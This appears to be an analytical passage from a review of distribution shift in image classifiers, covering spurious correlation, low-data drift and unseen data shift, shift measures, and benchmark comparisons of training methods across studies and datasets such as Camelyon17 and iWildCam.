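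The kind of shift also depends on which attribute is recorded. Suppose a collection of animal photographs has a few pictures from 9 p.m. and none from 3 a.m. If the recorded attribute is "day or night", night is scarce, which is low-data drift. If it is the hour, the same photographs give unseen data shift, because 3 a.m. never appears. Koh and colleagues concede something similar about their own categories, since a test domain may appear in training at a very low frequency.

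All this suggests that low-data drift and unseen data shift differ only in degree, but naming them separately has some practical value. An engineer with a few blue images knows that blue figures exist, can give them more weight, and can keep one or two back as a check. An engineer with none has to hope that what the network learned from red and green figures carries over. The best way to find out whether going from zero images to one matters on a particular dataset is to include N = 0 as the first point on the low-data curve and see whether accuracy jumps.

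### Empty cells in different patterns

A more radical objection is that all three shifts are shortages of images in some cells. A spurious-correlation set with images only on the diagonal would leave six of the nine cells empty, twice as many as in unseen data shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) says that spurious correlation can generally be seen as a result of *group selection bias*, because the mix of groups, such as landbirds on water, changes between training and test. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for spurious correlation, as a subpopulation shift in which the minority groups become as common as the others at test. Jeon and colleagues list Group DRO as a method for low-data drift only, although Sagawa and colleagues introduced it with experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

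The objection is correct about what the shifts have in common. But the number of empty cells doesn't determine what a classifier can learn from the rest. Consider this training set:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ellipse | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Heart | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A training set with no red hearts, green squares or blue ellipses has 6,000 images and three empty cells, like the set for unseen data shift, which has no blue images. In the first set, all colours and all shapes are equally common, but each colour rules out one shape. A classifier that uses only colour can therefore get half of the training images right, compared with a third in the set without blue images. The scattered gaps make colour a misleading clue to shape, which it isn't when the whole blue column is missing.

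One can measure the strength of the clue with *mutual information*, the amount that one property reveals about another:

I(colour; shape) = Σ p(colour, shape) × log₂ [p(colour, shape) / (p(colour) × p(shape))],

where the sum runs over all cells that contain images. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely answers. A second measure records whether every colour in the test set also occurs in training.

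| Training set | Empty cells | Information about shape from colour | Every test colour in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0 | 0 bits | Yes |
| Spurious correlation, diagonal only | 6 | log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits | Yes |
| Spurious correlation, N = 30 | Usually 0 | 1.52 bits | Yes |
| Three scattered cells empty | 3 | 0.58 bits | Yes |
| Low-data drift, N = 90, evenly drawn | 0 | 0 bits | Yes |
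| Unseen data shift | 3 | 0 bits | No |

The two measures separate the three shifts even when the number of empty cells is the same. They also show that spurious correlation is a matter of degree, since adding counterexamples gradually lowers the information towards zero.

However, the two measures give low-data drift the same result as an even mix. Telling these apart requires the frequencies of the colours themselves. Yang and colleagues measure imbalance with *normalised entropy*,

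−Σ p(v) log₂ p(v) / log₂ k,

where v runs over the values of the label or attribute and k is the number of values. It is 1 when all values are equally common. For the colours in the low-data set it is 0.69 with N = 90 and 0.63 with N = 1. At N = 0 it jumps back to 1 if k counts only the colours that occur in training, because red and green are perfectly balanced. A measure of rarity can therefore miss a colour that is absent altogether.

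Yang and colleagues add a yes-or-no check for whether the test set contains any subpopulation missing from training. If each cell counts as a subpopulation, the diagonal-only set also fails the check, because six of its cells are empty. Checking for missing colours instead of missing cells avoids confusing a new combination with a new colour.

### Ten colours and four shapes

Even if the three shifts are distinct in principle, an experiment may mix them. Wiles and colleagues mix spurious correlation with low-data drift on Shapes3D, for which their table of settings lists four shapes and ten object colours. They create the spurious correlation by pairing each shape with its own colour, which leaves six colours unpaired. In training, these six appear only among the N images from the full grid, but at test they are as common as the other four.

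Suppose again that each cell has 1,000 images, and let N = 10. The training set has 4,010 images, of which about six show one of the unpaired colours. These colours make up about 0.15% of the training set but 60% of the test set. If each draw is equally likely to give any of the ten colours, about two of the six unpaired colours will have no training images. So this test of spurious correlation also contains severe low-data drift and, for some colours, unseen data shift.

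The mixture makes scores hard to interpret. A classifier that recognises shapes in the four paired colours and guesses in the other six would have a test accuracy of 55%, although it takes no shortcut. A classifier that answers by colour whenever a figure has a paired colour, and recognises the shape otherwise, would score 70%, although it relies on the shortcut that the experiment is supposed to detect.

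Other datasets have milder versions of the problem. On SmallNORB, Wiles and colleagues pair five kinds of toy with five of the six lighting conditions, so the sixth is scarce. On Camelyon17, three hospitals contribute only tumour-free images and two contribute only images with tumours. If each hospital supplied the same number of images, 40% of the training set would show tumours, a slight class imbalance. On dSprites and MPI3D, the number of colours equals the number of shapes, so every colour is paired with a shape.

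The problem is with the recipe, not the distinction, because a pure spurious correlation is possible with ten colours and four shapes. Each shape could have two colours to itself and share a third equally with one other shape. If every colour has the same number of images, the four shapes are also equally common, and colour still provides 1.8 of the 2 bits needed to identify the shape. A simpler remedy is to keep the existing training set and report accuracy separately for paired and unpaired colours.

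Jeon and colleagues deliberately combine the three shifts, applying each to a different attribute. In one example, all squares are red, all ellipses yellow and all hearts blue, while the backgrounds are only orange or green. Object color is spuriously correlated with shape, and purple is an unseen background color. The shifts can appear alone, in pairs or all together, which gives seven possibilities. Since each shift has its own attribute, an experimenter can add or remove one without changing the others.

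### Properties that nobody recorded

The premise that images from the same cell always look the same is harder to defend outside drawn shapes. Suppose nobody recorded the size of the figures, and the red squares in training are mostly small while those at test come in all sizes. The appearance of the cell is an average over sizes:

p(image | red, square) = Σ p(image | red, square, size) × p(size | red, square).

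The first factor on the right is the same in both sets, but the second differs, so p(image | red, square) differs too. The premise fails for the recorded properties even though the program that draws the figures has not changed.

Adding size to the list restores the premise, as adding the scanner did in the hospital example. An experimenter can't prove that a list is complete but can find evidence that it isn't, for example by training a second classifier to tell a cell's training images from its test images. If the premise holds, no such classifier can do better than 50% on equal numbers of new images of each kind.

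*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a network to compare whole datasets in a similar way. It proves that the highest possible accuracy is half the integral of max(p, q), where p and q are the two distributions. This is 50% when the distributions are identical. Accuracy above 50% on red squares would show that their appearance had changed, but not that size was the reason.

The building-block argument also covers only one label and one attribute. With two attributes, a correlation can exist without showing up in any pair of variables. Suppose the training squares are red on orange or blue on green, and the hearts are red on green or blue on orange, with all four combinations equally common. Neither the figure's colour nor the background alone helps predict the shape, but together they determine it.

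The formal definition of Wiles and colleagues covers this case because it takes all the other properties as known. Their experiments use one attribute at a time, so they can't produce it. Yang and colleagues assume that the attributes are independent of each other, both overall and for a given label, so they give each attribute its own term and multiply the terms. Every term would equal 1 in this example, so their formula would show no spurious correlation.

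### Other ways to divide the shifts

Three other studies distinguish the kinds of shift differently. The table applies their definitions to the coloured shapes. In the first row, there are enough counterexamples to fill every cell, and in the second, the blue images contain an even mix of shapes.

| Training set | Wiles and colleagues | Koh and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
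|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour usually matches shape | Spurious correlation | Subpopulation shift, if each cell is a domain | Spurious correlation | Correlation shift |
| Few blue images | Low-data drift | Subpopulation shift | Attribute imbalance | Zero on both measures |
| No blue images | Unseen data shift | Hybrid | Attribute generalisation | Diversity shift |
| Few hearts in any colour | No separate name | Subpopulation shift, if each shape is a domain | Class imbalance | Removed by reweighting |

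In WILDS, Koh and colleagues describe the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals. Each domain d has a fixed distribution P_d of images and labels, and the training and test sets contain the domains in different shares q_d:

P_train = Σ q_d,train × P_d and P_test = Σ q_d,test × P_d.

In *domain generalisation*, none of the test domains appear in training, and the usual goal is a low average error. In *subpopulation shift*, all of the test domains appear in training but in different proportions than at test time, and the usual goal is a low error in the worst domain.

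How a spurious correlation is classified depends on what counts as a domain. If each colour is a domain, the mix of shapes among red figures is part of P_red and can't change, so the definition doesn't cover spurious correlations. If each cell is a domain, a spurious correlation is a subpopulation shift. The unseen data shift of Wiles and colleagues fits neither category exactly. Koh and colleagues would call it a hybrid, because the test set combines familiar domains (red and green figures) with a new one (blue figures).

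Yang and colleagues have four types, and class imbalance is one of them. They start from the probability of a label y given an image with core features x_core and attribute a:

p(y | x) = [p(x_core | y) / p(x_core)] × [p(a | y, x_core) / p(a | x_core)] × p(y).

Class imbalance changes the last factor, while spurious correlation and attribute imbalance change the middle one. In *attribute generalisation*, some attribute values are missing from training. For the blurred red figure in the spurious-correlation example, the first and last factors together give "square" a probability of 50%, and the middle factor of 1.99 raises it to 99.7%.

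For a clear red square, the middle factor is exactly 1, because the outline already shows the shape and the label adds no information about the colour. Their definition of a spurious correlation requires p(a | y, x_core) to be much larger than p(a | x_core), so taken literally it excludes clear figures, even if every training square is red. Yet networks do rely on shortcuts when the object is plainly visible. The formula describes how the training frequencies would bias an ideal classifier, but omits the order in which a real network learns its features.

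Researchers also use the term "subpopulation shift" loosely. Yang and colleagues apply it to all four types, including attribute values that appear only at test time. Koh and colleagues restrict it to domains that occur in training, and Barsbey and colleagues to changes in label frequency. A remedy for "subpopulation shift" could therefore be meant for rare classes, rare groups or new groups.

Ye and colleagues use only two categories, and give a formula for each. Let z be a feature that doesn't determine the label, such as colour, and let p and q be the training and test distributions. They put the values of z that occur in only one of the two sets into S, and the values that occur in both into T. The amounts of *diversity shift* and *correlation shift* are

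D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

D_cor and D_div both lie between 0 and 1. For three separate colours, the integrals become sums. If the training set contains only the diagonal, all three colours are in T, so D_cor is 2/3 and D_div is 0. If the training set instead lacks only the blue images, blue is the only colour in S, so D_div is ½ × 1/3, or 1/6, and D_cor is 0. Testing that second case on only blue images would raise D_div to 1.

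Low-data drift scores zero on both D_div and D_cor if the shapes are evenly mixed within each colour. With N = 90, all three colours occur in training and at test, so S is empty and D_div is 0. The shapes are equally common within each colour in both sets, so every difference in D_cor is also 0. Yet blue rises from 1.5% of the training images to 33.3% of the test images. Ye and colleagues describe the three shifts of Wiles and colleagues as very similar to their own two. This is true of spurious correlation and unseen data shift, but by these formulas it is not true of low-data drift.

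A shortage of blue images fits the description of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change in frequency but the labels for a given input don't. Dimitriadis and colleagues, who still used the two categories in 2026, describe diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. A defender of the two categories could say that a rare colour isn't a problem of distributions, because the right answer for each image stays the same and more data would solve it. But the right answer also stays the same under covariate shift, and real training sets are finite. One could extend the formulas with a third term, ½ ∫_T |p(z) − q(z)| dz, for values present in both sets but not equally common. It would be 0.32 in the example.

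In practice the difference may be smaller than the formulas imply. Ye and colleagues can't observe p and q directly, so they estimate both from features learned by a network, and place a value in S when the product of the two estimates is close to zero. For a very rare colour, that product could fall below the threshold, and their method would then report low-data drift as diversity shift.

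## Which methods help against which shift, and which shift is hardest

If spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift test different things, a method that helps against one may do little against the others. Four large studies have compared training methods across kinds of shift: Wiles et al. (2021), Ye et al. (2021), Yang et al. (2023) and Jeon et al. (2025).

Methods rank differently even on two datasets with the same kind of shift. To show that the shifts differ, the rankings therefore have to vary more between shifts than between datasets with the same shift.

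### Learned alterations and pretraining

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. The methods were five network architectures with standard training, four preset image augmentation schemes, one learned augmentation method, five domain generalisation methods, two adaptive methods and two pretraining methods.

| Shift | Most consistent | Also helped in most cases |
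|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN | ImageNet pretraining, random crops with colour jitter |
| Low-data drift | ImageNet pretraining | CycleGAN, most domain generalisation methods, random crops with colour jitter |
| Unseen data shift | ImageNet pretraining, random crops with colour jitter | DANN, CycleGAN, the other ready-made alterations |

CycleGAN, the method that learns its alterations, first trains a network to change an image's attribute and nothing else, such as turning a red square green. Wiles and colleagues then used it to give each training image a random attribute value, and trained the classifier only on the altered images. In the spurious-correlation set with N = 30, perfect alterations would put about 337 of the 3,030 images in each of the nine cells, so colour would no longer help to predict shape.

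CycleGAN suits spurious correlation because the training set has plenty of red, green and blue images to learn each colour from. In low-data drift with N = 90, it would have to learn blue from only that many images, and in unseen data shift it couldn't learn blue at all. It still helped against these two shifts, but less than pretraining did.

The method could also fail when the correlation is strong. Nearly every green training image shows an ellipse, so the network might learn to turn a red square into a green ellipse, which would still be labelled "square". A penalty for changes that the network can't undo discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

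Pretraining on ImageNet exposes a network to objects in many colours, sizes and positions, so it needs fewer blue examples to learn to recognise blue shapes. Wiles and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. It fits low-data drift better than spurious correlation, because a network that recognises both colour and shape well can still rely on colour. The size of the gain from pretraining is also uncertain. The experimenters enlarged the images to 224 × 224 pixels for the pretrained network, from only 64 × 64 in several datasets, and the larger input may have helped too.

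Four of the six datasets show simple objects (drawn shapes, toys, or objects on a robot arm), so these dominate any average over datasets. Under unseen data shift, pretraining did best on those four but not on the other two. Ready-made alterations or DANN did best on the tissue slides of Camelyon17, and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) or a plain four-layer network did best on the camera-trap photographs of iWildCam. Pretraining also didn't help against the spurious correlation on Camelyon17. An engineer therefore can't assume that the method with the best average will be the right choice for a real application.

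The effect of standard image augmentations also depended on the dataset. Inverting the colours improved accuracy on dSprites and Shapes3D but reduced it on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam. Colour jitter was essential on two of the simple datasets but hurt performance on Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an augmentation helps when it imitates how the attribute actually varies. This is plausible, but it's easier to explain results this way than to predict which augmentation will help.

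All of these gains are relative to a baseline that already oversamples scarce images. This may be why JTT, one of the adaptive methods, gave no consistent improvement. JTT trains a first classifier, then gives the images that classifier gets wrong 20 times the weight in a second round of training. Many of those images would come from scarce cells, which the baseline was already drawing more often.

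### ERM against 15 specialised methods

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on two groups of datasets, one where the shift came mostly from new attribute values and one where it came mostly from a changed correlation. The tables show eight of the 16 methods. A method scores +1 for each dataset where its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 for each where it is below, and 0 otherwise.

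**Accuracy where new attribute values dominate, from Ye and colleagues**

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5% | 63.3% | 42.6% | 94.7% | 70.5% | 0 |
| RSC | 82.8% | 62.9% | 43.6% | 94.9% | 71.1% | +2 |
| MMD | 81.7% | 63.8% | 38.3% | 94.9% | 69.7% | +2 |
| SagNet | 81.6% | 62.7% | 42.3% | 95.0% | 70.4% | +1 |
| IRM | 81.1% | 63.0% | 42.0% | 95.0% | 70.3% | −1 |
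| VREx | 81.8% | 63.5% | 40.7% | 94.1% | 70.0% | −1 |
| Group DRO | 80.4% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 95.2% | 68.9% | −1 |
| DANN | 81.1% | 62.9% | 39.5% | 94.9% | 69.6% | −2 |

**Accuracy where a changed correlation dominates, from Ye and colleagues**

| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 0 |
| RSC | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | −1 |
| MMD | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% | −1 |
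| SagNet | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% | −2 |
| IRM | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 0 |
| VREx | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | +1 |
| Group DRO | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | +1 |
| DANN | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% | −3 |

OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles, Terra Incognita consists of camera-trap photographs, and NICO shows animals and vehicles in different settings. RSC hides the features the network currently relies on most, MMD pushes the features from different domains towards the same distribution, and VREx penalises differences in error between domains. SagNet discourages the network from using style.

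RSC, MMD and SagNet score above ERM in the first table and below it in the second, while VREx and Group DRO do the opposite. No method scores above ERM in both. Ye and colleagues see this as a reason to test every method on both kinds of dataset.

The pattern is weaker than it looks from the scores, because they don't reflect the size of a gain or loss. SagNet gets a point on PACS for a lead of 0.1 percentage points, because ERM's error bar there rounds to zero. MMD gets three points for leads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points and loses one for trailing by 4.3 percentage points on Terra Incognita. Its score is therefore +2, although its average is lower than ERM's. Ye and colleagues caution that the score doesn't establish that one method is better than another.

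The advantage of VREx and Group DRO under a changed correlation comes entirely from Colored MNIST. This version has two classes and two colours, and the pairing reverses at test, which explains how ERM can do worse than guessing. Seven of the 15 methods beat ERM there by more than its error bar. None of those seven did so on CelebA, where four were clearly worse than ERM. The methods that help therefore differ between two datasets with the same kind of shift. NICO makes the pattern less clear still, because the only method that clearly beat ERM on it was RSC, which also did best on average in the other group.

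Across the 15 specialised methods, the correlation between scores on the two kinds of shift is −0.11, which is close to zero. This is poor evidence for a systematic trade-off, where methods that do well on one kind of shift tend to do badly on the other. It also doesn't support the view that the same methods do best on both.

### Balancing helps only with what the engineer has labelled

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on nine image datasets and three text datasets. They grouped the datasets by dominant shift and measured worst-group accuracy. In their main results, the methods improved on ERM for spurious correlations and rare classes, helped little with rare attribute values, and did no better than ERM, or did worse, when attribute values were missing from the training data.

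They then tested where balancing the data matters by balancing it either while the network learned its features or while it learned its last stage, which turns features into an answer. They compared each with ordinary training.

**Change in worst-group accuracy from balancing, in percentage points**

| Dominant shift | Balancing while learning features | Balancing while learning the last stage |
|---|---|---|
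| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare classes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attribute values | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Missing attribute values | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The large gain for spurious correlations agrees with the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, in which the features often contained the right information but the last layer used it badly. If blue images are rare, the features for blue shapes may be poor, and a new last layer can't fix that. If there are no blue images, there are none to balance. This is the best evidence in the four studies that the shifts damage different parts of a network, although the gain of 1.1 points for rare attribute values is small.

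The main results are harder to interpret because the methods had no attribute labels. Without them, a method that normally balances groups can only balance classes. In the low-data dataset of coloured shapes, the three shapes are equally common, so balancing them would change nothing, and such a method could hardly be expected to improve results on blue hearts.

The same should be true of a pure spurious correlation, but Waterbirds and CelebA also have rare classes. Drawing images from each class equally often raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1%, so some of the progress against spurious correlations may come from handling rare classes better. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs for which Yang and colleagues list only a spurious correlation, the best method gained 3.0 points.

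DFR gained much more on Waterbirds, from 69.1% to 89.0%. It usually retrains the last layer on the validation images, which on Waterbirds lack the correlation between bird type and background. If Yang and colleagues used it this way, the balanced backgrounds may explain the larger gain, even though DFR had no background labels.

Some apparent gains on missing attribute values are probably noise. On Living17, a set of animal photographs whose test set contains new subtypes of each class, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 27.7% and the best method had 33.1%. Giving rare classes more weight left the score at 27.7%, as expected if all the classes were the same size. Sampling the classes equally often should then make no difference either, but it scored 31.4%. With about 100 test images per class, a few images could produce that gap.

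### 26 methods on single and combined shifts

Jeon and colleagues ran the largest of the four comparisons, with more than 100,000 models, 26 methods and 168 pairs of training and test sets. Twenty of the methods involve training a network, and the other six use large pretrained models without further training. Three of the pairs come from datasets with natural shifts. The other 165 come from five datasets in which the experimenters controlled the shift: dSprites, Shapes3D, SmallNORB, CelebA and DeepFashion.

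Each of the five datasets has one label and three attributes. To test a single shift, the experimenters applied it to one of the three attributes, which gave nine setups per dataset across the three shifts. To test two shifts at once, they applied each to a different attribute, which gave six setups for each of the three combinations of shifts. Testing all three shifts together gave another six, for a total of 33. They also ran a control without any shift. For spurious correlations, 1% of the training images were counterexamples.

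The table gives accuracy averaged over the five datasets and all the shifts. L2D learns to alter the style of the training images, while PnD and OccamNets are designed to avoid spurious correlations.

| Method | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% |
| L2D | 66.4% | 82.6% |
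| PnD | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| OccamNets | 65.0% | 77.6% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% |
| SagNet | 61.1% | 81.6% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% |

Pretraining the ordinary network raised its accuracy by 19 points, about twice the gain from the best training method without pretraining. RandAugment and AutoAugment, two ready-made sets of image alterations, did best in both columns. With pretraining, most of the specialised methods scored close to ordinary training, but PnD and OccamNets scored almost four points lower.

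Larger networks didn't help without pretraining. A ResNet-101 scored 57.0% and a vision transformer 49.6%, both below the much smaller ResNet-18. This isn't surprising, since the training sets had at most 1,600 images and often fewer than 250.

Alterations worked on such small sets, which seems to conflict with Wiles and colleagues' finding that ready-made alterations did poorly when the training set shrank. However, their small sets might contain only one or two scarce images, and an alteration can't replace the missing ones. Wiles and colleagues also balanced the data for their baseline, whereas Jeon and colleagues describe theirs as minimising the plain average error.

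Jeon and colleagues draw three main conclusions about the shifts themselves:

- Spurious correlation is the hardest of the three, followed by unseen data shift and then low-data drift.
- Combined shifts are harder on average than single ones, but adding another shift to a spurious correlation lowers accuracy very little.
- A method that helps against one shift tends to help against the others, even if its designers had only one in mind.

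### Whether a gain on one shift carries over

The last conclusion seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who found no method that beat ordinary training (ERM) on both of their groups of datasets. The findings differ partly because the two studies mostly tested different methods, sharing only Group DRO, IRM and SagNet besides ordinary training. In Jeon and colleagues' results with pretraining, all three are within 1.3 points of the ordinary network, so there is very little gain to carry over from one shift to another.

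The methods that clearly helped in the newer study were pretraining and ready-made alterations. Ye and colleagues used a pretrained network for every method on five of their seven datasets and applied a common set of alterations, so their comparison largely shows what a specialised method adds to a network that already has these advantages.

Ready-made image alterations also raised the ResNet-18's accuracy when there was no shift. A method that makes a network better at recognising shapes will tend to help with rare, new and misleading colours, as well as on an ordinary test. Consistent gains therefore imply only that better features are useful under all three shifts, not that the shifts are the same problem.

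The datasets could also explain some of the disagreement. Jeon and colleagues build every shift from the same five datasets, while Ye and colleagues compare new styles of drawing on PACS with misleading colours on the handwritten digits of Colored MNIST. A method could therefore change rank between the two because of the images, the number of classes or the network, rather than the type of shift. Ye and colleagues used a small two-layer network only on Colored MNIST, where nearly all of the large gains appeared.

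The experimenters also chose settings differently. The effect of a penalty such as IRM can depend heavily on its strength, which is adjustable. Ye and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings at a time, as in DomainBed, and on Colored MNIST and CelebA they used images from the test domain to choose among them. Jeon and colleagues tried three learning rates on the controlled datasets and list only one value for most method-specific settings. They chose among settings by accuracy on validation images with the same shift as the training set.

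Such validation images are nearly useless for choosing a method that avoids shortcuts. On CelebA, a spurious-correlation set has 227 images, of which 15%, or 34 images, go to validation. Only about 1% are counterexamples, so the validation set will often contain none. A classifier that relies entirely on hair colour could then look as good as one that ignores it. An engineer who doesn't know the test distribution has the same problem, so the results with these validation images may be closer to what a penalty would achieve in practice. The results with test images are closer to what it could achieve with ideal settings.

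Pretraining can reverse the effect of a method. Without pretraining, PnD was 5.7 points better than ordinary training, but with pretraining it was 3.9 points worse. The older study's biggest gains against a changed correlation came on a dataset without pretraining, which may help explain them. But that dataset also had the crudest cue, and its settings were chosen using test images, so nobody can separate the three explanations using these results.

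The two studies are compatible if read narrowly. General improvements to a network's features tend to help against every shift, while specialised penalties have small, inconsistent effects that depend on the dataset and settings. The results of Wiles and colleagues also fit this pattern. On average, pretraining, CycleGAN and simple alterations all helped against all three shifts, and only their ranking changed from one shift to another.

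### Why average accuracy makes spurious correlation look hardest

Jeon and colleagues rank the shifts' difficulty by accuracy over the whole test set, but the same degree of failure lowers that accuracy more under one shift than under another. On the grid of three shapes and three colours, a classifier that always answers by colour scores 33.3%, while one that guesses on every blue shape and names all the others correctly scores 77.8%. Their scores differ by 44 points even though each classifier fails as completely as its shift would normally make it fail.

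The gap has two causes. The misleading colour affects six of the nine test cells, while the missing colour affects only three. In the affected cells, the classifier that uses the shortcut is always wrong, whereas the one that guesses is right a third of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to combined shifts. Suppose the object's colour is the misleading attribute and one of three background colours is missing from training. A classifier that answers by object colour is right on a third of the images with familiar backgrounds. If the new background makes its answers random, it is still right on a third of the images with that background. Adding the second shift doesn't lower accuracy because the first had already reduced it to chance.

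When low-data drift and unseen data shift occur together, the classifier can still score above chance. If one object colour is rare and one background colour is missing from the training data, 4/9 of the test images have neither problem. A classifier that gets these right and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of 4/9 + (5/9 × 1/3), or 63.0%.

**Accuracy on the grid if each shift causes complete failure**

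| Shifts in the training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Low-data drift or unseen data shift | 77.8% |
| Low-data drift and unseen data shift | 63.0% |
| Spurious correlation | 33.3% |
| Spurious correlation with either or both of the others | 33.3% |

Jeon and colleagues report a similar pattern. They too found that spurious correlation was harder than the other two shifts combined, and that adding those two to it made almost no difference. The table also matches their finding that combining more shifts makes classification harder. The average is 63.0% for the three single shifts, 43.2% for the three pairs and 33.3% for all three together. Some of that decline occurs because spurious correlation appears in one of the three single shifts, two of the three pairs and the only triple. The table can't replace the experiment, because real classifiers don't fail completely, but a similar pattern could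 appear even if classifiers coped equally badly with each shift.

Changing the number of colours can reverse which shift looks harder. On the ten-colour version of Shapes3D that Wiles and colleagues built, a classifier that takes the shortcut only for the paired colours scores 70%, while one that guesses only on the missing colours scores 40%. Unseen data shift would therefore look much harder than spurious correlation.

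One remedy is to measure how far a classifier is from complete failure:

share avoided = (accuracy − accuracy under complete failure) / (100% − accuracy under complete failure).

Suppose a network scores 60% on the grid under spurious correlation and 85% under unseen data shift. It has avoided 40% of the possible loss from the correlation and 32% of that from the missing colour. The correlation therefore looks far harder when judged by average accuracy, but slightly easier when judged by the share of possible loss avoided. Calculating that share requires the experimenter to decide what counts as complete failure, which is simple for coloured shapes but much less so for photographs.

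Some of the extra difficulty of spurious correlations is nevertheless real. Every property in CelebA has two values, so a spurious correlation and a missing attribute value each affect half of the test images. Relying completely on the shortcut gives 50% accuracy, while guessing on the missing value gives 75%, because a misleading cue causes more errors than having no information. An engineer who cares about the total number of errors on an even mix of images therefore has good reason to worry more about spurious correlations.

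### Unequal training sets and unequal doses

Training set size is another possible reason for the ranking. Jeon and colleagues list how many images they used for each dataset and shift.

| Dataset | Spurious correlation | Low-data drift | Unseen data shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 1,091 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| CelebA | 227 | 224 | 224 |
| DeepFashion | 97 | 112 | 96 |
| Shapes3D | 65 | 624 | 192 |
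| SmallNORB | 127 | 1,600 | 500 |

On Shapes3D and SmallNORB, the low-data sets are roughly ten times as large as the spurious-correlation sets, and the sets for unseen data shift are about three to four times as large. The sizes follow the same order as the difficulty ranking, so these two datasets would favour that ranking even if the shifts were equally hard. Jeon and colleagues noticed this problem and based the ranking mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where the sizes nearly match. The comparison is fairer as a result, but a general claim about three kinds of shift then rests largely on drawn shapes and one set of portraits.

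The dSprites sets have the same number of images but differ in variety. A spurious correlation between shape and one attribute leaves 27 of the 81 combinations, apart from the counterexamples, while removing one value of an attribute leaves 54. The network therefore sees about 40 images of each remaining combination under the spurious correlation and about 20 when a value is removed. On CelebA, both shifts leave eight of 16 combinations, which is another reason to give its results more weight.

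Some datasets have very few counterexamples. The totals in the table are consistent with 11 on dSprites, three on CelebA, two on SmallNORB and one each on Shapes3D and DeepFashion. If the experimenters took the validation images out of these totals, the single counterexample on Shapes3D had a one-in-five chance of landing in the validation set. In that case, the network would have trained on a perfect correlation, which Wiles and colleagues exclude.

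The three shifts also have no common unit of severity. Unseen data shift is the extreme case of low-data drift, so it should usually be the harder of those two. A spurious correlation with 1% counterexamples is close to the strongest possible, but it is not obvious whether it is as severe as a low-data drift in which one colour makes up 1% of the training images. An experimenter could make the correlation easier by adding counterexamples, or unseen data shift harder by removing more colours. Ranking the three shifts therefore requires measuring accuracy at several levels of severity for each, and the ranking would hold only for the attributes and datasets tested.

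## Datasets collected in the wild contain several shifts at once

In a controlled dataset, an experimenter decides how many images of each label and attribute go into training. Hospitals and camera traps record whichever patients and animals appear, and a benchmark made from their images usually splits them only by hospital or camera, with some used for training and others for testing. Camelyon17 and iWildCam are the two best-known examples. Wiles and colleagues used both, along with datasets of drawn shapes and toys.

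### Tissue from five hospitals, animals from 323 cameras

Camelyon17 consists of small square images cut from 50 stained slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five hospitals. The classifier predicts whether the tissue contains a breast tumour that has spread. In the version most researchers use, from the WILDS collection, Koh and colleagues used three hospitals for training, one for validation and one for testing. They chose the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. Their ERM network correctly classified 93.2% of held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3% of those from the test hospital.

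iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps and 182 possible answers. The official split uses 243 cameras for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. For comparison, Koh and colleagues also set aside photographs that the training cameras took on other days. ERM was right on 75.7% of these and on 71.6% of the photographs from new test cameras, a drop of only four points. Its *macro F1* fell much further, from 47.0 to 31.0. This measure gives each species a score that goes down both when the classifier misses the animal and when it names it wrongly, then averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Much of the damage therefore seems to be among species with few photographs, although the mix of species also differs between the two test sets.

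The number of training hospitals or cameras matters as well as the number of images. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) shows that, in a simplified linear model, error on new domains is high when there are fewer training domains than independent ways in which domains differ. With three hospitals, a network trains on only three combinations of stain, scanner and slide preparation, so it has little chance to learn which of these can vary without affecting the diagnosis. The problem should be smaller with 243 cameras.

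Testing on a single hospital has a similar weakness, because the score may reflect something peculiar to that hospital. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes using several test domains for a more precise measurement.

### What changes at a new camera

Suppose an engineer trains on two cameras and tests on a third, which stands in a different forest. The counts below are invented.

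| Camera | Deer | Foxes | Bobcats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, forest | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Training, grassland | 50 | 940 | 10 |
| Test, another forest | 200 | 500 | 300 |

If the recorded attribute is the camera, the example is an unseen data shift, because no training photographs come from the third camera. The trees in its view, its height above the ground and its flash may all differ from those in training. Bobcats also rise from 1% of the photographs in training to 30% at test, which is the rare-class problem. If the recorded attribute is the habitat, the example contains a spurious correlation, because deer appear in 90% of the forest photographs in training but only 20% at test.

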